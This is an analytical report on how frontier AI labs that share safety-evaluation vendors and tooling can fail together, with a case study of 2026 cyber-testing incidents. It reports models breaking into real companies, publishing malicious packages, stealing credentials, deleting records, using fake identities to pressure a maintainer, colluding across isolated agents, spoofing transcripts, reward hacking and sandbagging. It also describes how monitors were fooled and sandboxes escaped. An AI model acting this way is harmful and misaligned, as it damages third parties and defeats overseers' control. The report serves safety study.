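# Correlated failure when frontier AI labs share evaluation infrastructure

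## Safety checks, shared infrastructure and what independence means

Frontier AI labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They usually put a new model through a pre-release safety evaluation, which tests for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon, and for troubling behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run the model. A lab does much of this testing itself and gives part of it to outside evaluators, or vendors, which may be companies, non-profits or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations, test models for OpenAI, and METR also tests them for Anthropic.

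Evaluation infrastructure is everything a safety test depends on: the evaluator, the software that runs the model, the tasks, the graders, the isolated computers and the underlying cloud services. If two checks share one of these, a single fault in it can undermine both, so passing both may provide closer to one check's worth of evidence than two. Reliability engineers call two or more failures with one shared cause a common-cause failure. A version of this happened in 2026, when models from four labs reached real computer systems during tests by one vendor, Irregular.

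Labs still have good reasons to use outside evaluators. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that partners offer an independent assessment and more diverse test environments than it could build alone. A government evaluator also has no commercial stake in the result. But in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name in February 2025, AISI thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

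### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a lab asks an evaluator to test how well a nearly finished model can hack. If the evaluator is AISI, it first asks for the model the lab plans to ship and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch the lab's safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the staff who know the model best. All of this is commercially sensitive, so AISI restricts each kind of access to a named list of people and uses code names for the company and the testing exercise.

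Because time is usually short, AISI writes its tasks, scoring rules and a draft of its report before the model arrives. Its quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result leads to slower manual testing, and the deepest tier, in which experts probe the model themselves, can take several weeks.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise long before then, while the lab is using the model internally. In September 2026, leading labs promised to give evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this promise but warns that much depends on how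 labs carry it out. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the promise.

Once evaluators have access, they run the model in a harness, which is software that gives the model a task and tools and records what it does. AISI publishes an open-source harness called Inspect, and AISI's *Tutorial* describes its parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that produces an answer to each, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. The solver calls the model once for a simple question but runs a loop for a hacking task. In the loop, the model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model writes its next command, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on messages, time or cost. The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing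 environment that should keep the model away from real systems.

A grader then scores each run. It can be a human expert, an AI model working from a marking scheme, or a program that compares the answer with a known one. AISI calibrates its AI graders against scores from human experts. When an Inspect task uses an AI grader and the evaluator does not choose one, the model under test grades its own answers by default.

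After the evaluator reports back, the lab decides what to do, and it has more options than a plain yes or no. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It admitted some uncertainty and kept the previous version's biological safeguards. Because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin against hacking misuse and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests.

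It then released the same model in two forms, Fable for everyone, with strong safeguards, and Mythos for vetted users, with looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement. A wrong test result can therefore cause harm even when the model didn't need to be held back, because the lab may choose safeguards suited to a weaker model.

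### Capture-the-flag tests, with the safeguards off

Evaluators often test hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, which come from the training of human security experts. Someone hides a piece of text, the flag, on a computer, and the player has to retrieve it.

In the Inspect tutorial's small capture-the-flag example, the harness places the model in a sandboxed Linux machine, prompts it to find a flag in a given format, and lets it run shell commands and Python code. The model passes if its answer contains the right flag. It gets three attempts, and the conversation stops at thirty messages. In larger versions, the flag is on a different machine on a simulated network, the scenario involves a fictional company, and the model has to break in by whatever method it can find. AISI likes the format because a program can score it and because it suits both simple tasks and long, multi-step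 ones, but a capture-the-flag prompt is by design an instruction to attack something.

Evaluators commonly give that instruction to a model with its safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocking systems that a lab puts around a released model. With them on, the model would fail many hacking tasks because it refused or a filter stepped in, and a refusal can look much like an inability in the results. The lab would learn about its filters but little about the model. Anthropic's stated aim in such tests is to "measure what the underlying model can do", and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes running without cyber safeguards as standard practice. Removing only the outer filters leaves the model's own safety training in place, whereas a helpful-only version also lacks that training.

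Tests with the safeguards on are still useful. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, collects the association's practices. It recommends testing models both with and without safeguards, since customers normally use only the version with them.

Anthropic adds that testing without safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-security agency, issued guidance on this kind of test. *Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk. That leaves only the sandbox, and any monitoring around it, to keep a model instructed to attack from reaching the internet.

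### How a check can fail

For safety, the worst outcome is usually a miss, in which a check passes a model that has the dangerous property the check looks for. Faulty equipment causes some misses. If a task lacks a file that the solution needs, no model can solve it, and every model looks weaker than it is. A weak harness or a tight budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) has a similar effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of long hacking tasks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at 100 million, so even that result is a lower bound on what the models could do.

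Safety checks could also miss problems because of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by letting the model understand that high scores might block its deployment. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison runs. This makes the good result harder to interpret.

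A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a check reports a danger that the model does not pose. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Leaked test questions can also inflate scores, because they may end up in the training data of later models. An inflated score causes a false alarm on a test of dangerous ability, but a miss on a test of good behaviour, where a high score counts as safe.

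In a containment failure, the model acts on systems outside the test environment. AISI detected one on 28 July 2026 and disclosed it a week later. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a single hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs the AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. The harm in a containment failure comes from the testing itself, and the score may still be accurate.

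Evaluators may also have confidential access to an unreleased model, a version of it that refuses nothing, and notes on how to get past its safeguards. A leak of any of these is dangerous however well the tests went.

Sometimes a test cannot run at all, because the lab does not grant access or the evaluator has had to suspend testing. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that AISI had no part in the pre-release testing of that model, a first for an Anthropic release. After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it could not resume most of its work until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The lab at least knows when a test has not run, but when a test runs and misses a problem, the lab believes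 it has a clean result.

### Independence

When people call an evaluator independent, they normally mean that the lab does not control it and that it has no stake in the result. Probability theory uses the word differently. Two events A and B are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

that is, if the chance of both happening equals the product of their separate chances. Put another way, learning that A has happened tells you nothing about whether B has.

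Suppose there are 100 dangerous models and two safety checks, each of which misses 10 of the models. If the misses are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes both checks is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in 100. Now suppose that both checks use the same AI grader, and that every miss happens because this grader fails to recognise certain dangerous answers. The same 10 models then pass both checks, so the second check catches nothing that the first one missed. The chance of a double miss is 0.1, ten times what it would be if the misses were independent.

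Each check has a 10% miss rate in both cases, so nobody could discover the problem by studying the checks one at a time. Real pairs of checks probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. Reliability engineers measure where with the beta factor, which is the fraction of one component's failure probability that comes from causes it shares with the others.

Safety checks can be fully independent in one sense and not at all in the other. A government institute and a non-profit may both be free of any influence from the lab but still run the same evaluation harness, and so miss the same problems.

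### Stacked checks and parallel labs

Sharing takes two forms, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Stacked checks are several checks on the same model, arranged so that a danger gets through only if all of them miss it. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged the risk from the model's ability to automate AI research to be low, and METR's outside testing produced findings consistent with that. How much METR's agreement adds depends on whether its tests could have caught an error in Anthropic's. When stacked checks share infrastructure, one fault can make them all fail at once, so a dangerous model is more likely to get through.

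Parallel labs are several labs that each rely on the same kind of check for their own models. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that AISI's July incident also involved models from both companies. Sharing a provider need not make any one lab more likely to suffer a failure, but it means that any kind of failure at the provider can affect all of them at the same time. A break-in at one evaluator could expose the unreleased models of several labs, and a pause in its work could leave all of them without a test.

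The same provider can be one of several layers of checks at a lab and also be shared between labs, as METR is when it forms one layer of Anthropic's checks and one layer of OpenAI's. These two roles still need separate calculations, because how often a dangerous model passes every check does not show how many labs will be in trouble at the same time.

Anyone who relies on these checks will want to know how much sharing infrastructure weakens the checks' independence, and how to estimate that from the few incidents on record. They will also want to know when diversity is worth the money and effort. Diversity here means deliberately using different providers, tools or methods so that one fault does not reach every check.

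## The 2026 testing incidents that reached four labs through one vendor

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and measures how well AI models can attack them. It has about 50 employees, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In the first seven months of 2026, models from all four labs broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

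### What happened in the tests

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges set in the networks of fictional companies. The prompts for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models stated that there was no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew about the connection until late July.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, describes a scenario that caused trouble for several labs. In it, the model has to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company's production database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name. They normally check that such names are unused, but this time they overlooked a little-known real domain that matched. The instructions gave the model the name and the simulated target's internal addresses. The model stayed inside the simulation in most runs,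 but in a handful, usually after hundreds of steps, it found the real domain on the internet and attacked that instead.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did this in four runs. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but this never made it stop. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

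Two other Claude models left the simulation in different scenarios. Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 alternatives, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

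OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Google's Gemini got into systems at three companies. Willison (2026) quotes Google as saying that the model ended each intrusion after determining that it had reached a real company.

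| Lab | Model | When it happened | Who was affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | More than one third party | 9 September |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, internal research model | April or later | Three organisations | 30 July |
| Google | Gemini | May | Three companies | 18 September |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | One company | 5 August |
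| OpenAI | Not named | Not stated | One website | 4 August |

### Discovery and disclosure

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. It started on 23 July, found signs of internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

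Irregular then notified OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI's openness about Hugging Face had led, through a competitor and a vendor they shared, to the discovery that OpenAI's models had been involved in a second set of break-ins.

The public found out more slowly. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and OpenAI followed on 4 August. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported Meta's case from unnamed sources. A letter from US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates Meta's own disclosure to 5 August. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026).

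Google knew about its cases in July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. It thought they did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the relevant developers in late July. That is hard to reconcile with Irregular's post of 14 August, which claimed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", because Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks. Anyone relying on that post in August would have counted only three affected labs.

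Anthropic's first count was also too low. To publish quickly, it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they included the January incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude's review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

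The January date means the labs were exposed for about six months. It also complicates Constantin's account, which places the incidents in May. That month fits Google's cases, but Meta's happened in July and Anthropic's span several months.

### Why the two published rates differ

In its July review, Anthropic found six runs among 141,006 in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Counted by incident, of which there were three, the rate was about one per 47,000 runs. Irregular reported that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations".

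Those figures have different denominators, although they look compatible. Anthropic's figure covers cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and it does not appear to be limited to Irregular's tests. Irregular's figure covers models from several labs, but only in its own more elaborate tests. Irregular never gave a total number of incidents or simulations, so nobody outside the company can calculate the number of incidents from its rate.

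Counting more transcripts can make the same events look much rarer. After the wider search, Anthropic had seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, not because the tests had become safer.

Neither rate measures how often a model attacks real systems when it has an open connection and is stuck on a hacking task, which is what a lab would want to know. The closest figure comes from AISI's July incident, where every run had internet access and 10 of 122 (about 8%) involved unsanctioned actions. The set-up differed from Irregular's in ways described below, so the 8% does not apply there, but it does show how much a rate can understate the problem when it includes many uneventful runs.

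Even a rate of one in 10,000 would not be reassuring, because Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a single release. Suppose it runs 5,000, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of an incident. The chance of at least one is then

1 − 0.9999^5000 ≈ 0.39.

Real runs are not independent, though. The open connection exposed every run in that environment at once. Almost none of them could have reached a real company if it had been closed.

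### Root cause, coupling factor and missing barrier

Reliability engineers distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure, the fault itself, from the coupling factor, the shared feature that spreads the fault to several places.

The root cause of these incidents was the open internet connection. The name clash made them worse by giving models a real target that looked like the right one, but it would have been harmless on a sealed network. Two of Anthropic's three original incidents happened without a name clash.

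It is less clear why the connection was open. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and that the company fixed this the same day. EconoTimes, relaying Bloomberg's report, adds that he cited time pressure. Irregular usually has to finish its tests in 48 to 72 hours.

Anthropic describes a misconfiguration too, but it also blames a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Irregular seems to accept some of this, since it now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers. The two causes need different fixes. An automatic network check would catch a forgotten setting, but if the companies understood the intended set-up differently, each could do its part correctly and still leave the connection open. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic,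 so an open connection may not have looked like a mistake to everyone who saw it.

The coupling factor was Irregular's shared test environment. According to OpenAI, Irregular told it that related incidents at other labs came from that environment. Sharing it let a single error reach four labs and, at one of them, four successive Claude models. Shortly before Google's cases became public, Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its ties with them had grown stronger.

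Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Either company could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs as the tests ran, or reviewed the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic was relying mainly on network isolation, with its usual filters off. It later wrote that its production safeguards "would add a layer of defense these incidents lacked".

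Irregular defends its monitoring by saying that this kind of test is unusually hard to watch. An ordinary security monitor looks for signs of an attack, but in a hacking test nearly everything the model does looks like one. The monitor has to distinguish an attack on the simulated company from an attack on a real one, perhaps hundreds of steps into a run. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that this seemed like a problem to solve before offering the service. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was also critical, calling blocking internet access a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

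Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught the three original incidents:

- The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.
- The filters that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two.
- A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught two, but missed the Mythos 5 incident.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A monitor that relies on the model's own account of its situation can fail for the same reason as the model.

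### The model as the last barrier

With the connection open and the filters off, only the model's own behaviour could prevent harm. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and seemed to believe it. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

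Its researchers had meanwhile rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw to test whether their actions changed. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model was more willing to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuit of its task.

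Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop is less encouraging than it looks. Google reported that Gemini stopped all three times, which is good news, but three cases are too few to show that it would do so reliably. The shared fault explains how the models reached the internet, but what they did there depended on the model and partly on luck.

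### One incident or many?

In its August post, Irregular said that the later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue as Anthropic's first one, that they were "not materially separate incidents", and that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario". Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson had already called the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients were affected. After Google's confirmation in September, Irregular said that the breaches at all four labs were part of the same issue.

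Anthropic's account doesn't fit the claim about a single scenario. Anthropic says each of its three original incidents involved a different fictional challenge, and only one included the clash of names. The matching domain cannot explain why Mythos 5 published malicious software or why the research model scanned thousands of targets.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the post in The Record. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. He also noticed that Irregular gives three explanations for the clash of names: its staff made an oversight, which would be a failure of process; the domain was too obscure to find, which would be an unavoidable limitation; and new domains can appear after a test has been designed, which would be an accident of timing. Woodward argues that Irregular's proposal to recheck its scenarios continually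 would directly address only the third.

Woodward is right about the word "incident", because a company whose database a model has altered has suffered an incident of its own. Irregular can still reasonably argue that one fault lay behind all the break-ins, provided that the fault is the open connection rather than the scenario with the matching name.

How to count the incidents depends on the purpose. To show how many labs a single fault can reach, they count as one fault affecting four labs. The same count applies when estimating how often labs fail together, because treating the incidents as four unrelated failures would hide the dependence. The measure of harm is the number of organisations affected, which is unknown. Several labs' models attacked the same domain, so adding up the labs' figures would count it more than once.

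Constantin similarly distinguishes between four labs independently losing control of four models, which would be about what AI can do, and one badly configured test environment, which is about managing suppliers. Anthropic's later findings suggest that the incidents were also partly about what AI can do.

### A test with intended internet access

Other containment failures that summer had different causes, and ComplexDiscovery warns against treating them all as one repeated failure. In one of its examples, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, retrieved the answers to a test from the code-sharing site GitHub because the list of sites it could visit was too permissive.

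In AISI's July incident, internet access was part of the test's design. AISI was using seven models to compare two simulated networks, and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real harm.

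AISI's test also had faults. In some runs, an error made the task appear impossible to complete within the intended scope. AISI had not told the agents what internet use was allowed, and it had no monitoring designed for the test. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the behaviour began, whereas Irregular's fault had gone unnoticed for months. AISI staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the detection.

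Beyond the shared configuration error, one lab's model also made it easier for another's to misbehave. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left behind. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token (a credential much like a password) that another lab's agent had left in public. That agent was almost certainly Mythos 5, since AISI found no unsanctioned actions by any third model. Blocking internet access would have prevented this, as would running the two labs' models at different times and removing what the first left behind before starting the second.

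XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the follow-up work that Anthropic and AISI published in October. Both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training, or it could be that those models recognised they were being evaluated. If they did recognise it, their better results would be weak evidence of how they act when they think nobody is testing them.

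### A sandbox that the models broke

In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped a closed sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. Neither an open connection nor a shared vendor caused the break-in. According to Robinson's *The HuggingFace Hack*, Hugging Face dated the intrusion to 11–13 July and reported it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its part.

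METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI, unpaid, and published its report on 26 August. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

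This last finding is a concern for anyone who searches transcripts for incidents, as Anthropic did. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal its actions in the Irregular cases, but such a search depends on the transcripts being complete and accurate. Network records kept outside the model's reach would provide a separate check.

The three cases also call for different fixes. Irregular needed to close a connection that should never have been open, and AISI needed to limit one it had opened on purpose. OpenAI needed a sandbox strong enough to hold models that can discover new vulnerabilities, because a correctly configured network would not have contained them.

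METR is involved in the follow-up to all three. In September, Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate its four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. AISI also plans a METR review. On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is some evidence that not all evaluators had the problem, although Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

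### Containment failures and misses

The Irregular case shows directly that a fault at one vendor can defeat containment for several labs. It is much weaker evidence that the labs' safety checks miss the same dangers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported that Irregular's scores were wrong, or that a model had passed a hacking test it should have failed. A model that spends a run attacking the wrong company might score too low, but a handful of such runs among thousands would barely change the overall score.

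Anthropic did miss an alignment problem. Its audits before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. Anthropic explains that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's scope. AISI, which ran its test separately, was also surprised by how far Mythos 5 went. The two organisations may have had the same blind spot, but they could also have been surprised for different reasons. Neither account traces the surprise to a shared tool or test.

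The response to the incidents could make shared misses more likely. Semafor reported on 7 August that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Irregular believes hacking scenarios are less realistic without the internet, because real attackers use it. If so, its tests may now underestimate what models can do for all its customers at once. Irregular has promised a white paper on when evaluators should allow access, but it still had no publication date in early November. Anthropic has set requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

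A shared miss would also be harder to discover. The break-ins left traces on other people's computers and in the labs' own records, but nobody looked until an unrelated incident at OpenAI prompted them to. If a grader marked dangerous answers as harmless, no outside company would have a damaged database to investigate.

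## Which vendors, harnesses and cloud services the labs share

Most people learned that four labs relied on Irregular's test environment only after it had failed. Outsiders can find much of this sharing in advance from what labs and evaluators publish. The labs' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, name many of the outside testers, and several evaluators list their past work. An analyst can use these sources to build a dependency map, which records the organisations, software and services that each check relies on.

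### Who tests whose models

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight AI developers. It lists nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5 and two, AISI and Apollo Research, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google and xAI used outside testers without naming them, and the Chinese developer Z.ai worked with a state research academy. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4 or for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

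The evaluators' own pages fill some of the gaps. *Publications* shows that Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 too, along with three earlier Claude models and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists contributions to 16 system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, twelve for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so one of the three Anthropic contributions isn't really a test result.

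A vendor that changes its name can be counted twice. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names Pattern Labs as one of its testers. Pattern Labs is the earlier name of Irregular, so both names refer to the same cyber vendor.

More recent documents add further links:

- Anthropic's system cards describe METR's tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and AISI's tests of Opus 5 on simulated networks.
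- Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, also names the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but not the risks it tested for.
- Irregular published assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in July.
- Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that it was still testing OpenAI's models after the summer's incidents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that AISI and Apollo tested the same model.
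- Google named some testers when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. AISI had early access, and Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode provided assessments.

The table below covers the four labs whose models broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. A dash means only that these documents name no such test.

| Evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Automated AI research (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1) | Automated AI research, self-replication, sabotage (GPT-5) | – | – |
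| Apollo Research | Deception, sabotage, sandbagging (Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5) | Scheming and sabotage (most releases since GPT-4o) | Risk not stated (Gemini 3) | Sabotage, evading oversight, sandbagging (Muse Spark) |
| Irregular | Hacking (Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards) | Hacking (o3 to GPT-6 Astra) | Hacking (Gemini) | Hacking (Muse Spark 1.1) |
| AISI | Misalignment (Sonnet 4.5), hacking (Opus 5) | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, safeguards (GPT-5) | Risk not stated (Gemini 3) | – |
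| CAISI | Risk not stated | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, safeguards (GPT-5) | – | – |
| Gray Swan | Safeguards against hacking (Fable 5.1) | Hijacking by hidden instructions, safeguards on biology (GPT-5) | – | – |
| Others | Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs (safeguards against hacking) | SecureBio (biology), FAR.AI (safeguards), Microsoft (several harms) | Vaultis, Dreadnode | – |

Each row shows the labs that one evaluator's failure could affect. Irregular and Apollo have each tested models from all four labs. A failure at METR may reach further than its row suggests, because its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to every participating company's most capable internal models.

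The columns show where a lab might have overlapping checks, but one check can back up another only if both test for the same danger. Three outside groups, Irregular, AISI and CAISI, tested the hacking skill of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR is the only outside group in the table that tested Anthropic's or OpenAI's models for the ability to automate AI research. If METR's methods missed something, neither lab would have a second outside evaluator to catch it.

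Some of this sharing is a side effect of labs adopting outside testing. Meta had no reported outside tests for Llama 4, but by July 2026 it was using Apollo and Irregular, which already worked for its competitors. This brought Meta more scrutiny but also exposed it to the fault in Irregular's test environment.

More labs may come to share evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the lab can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Frontier Model Forum still calls the supply of such evaluators "relatively nascent", so labs that start hiring them are likely to end up with the same few organisations.

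### When the evaluator depends on the lab

An outside test can share a component with the lab's own test even if no other evaluator is involved. For example, according to the Anthropic system card, METR's work on Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, together with background on earlier models. METR also ran three tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model.

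On the two METR tests that needed the most judgement, Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level, which added support for Anthropic's view that the model could not fully automate AI research. But if the benchmark scores had been wrong, the error could have affected both organisations' conclusions. METR also said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

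OpenAI's new programme gives evaluators much better access, and with it more dependence of this kind. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants:

- Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them.
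- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, using its own software.

The last two descriptions come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz. Four organisations with different methods should find more than one would. But OpenAI will provide the model versions, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment, so a gap in its records could mislead several of the organisations at once. METR's discovery of spoofed transcripts in the Hugging Face case suggests this is a practical concern.

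### Inspect and its task collection

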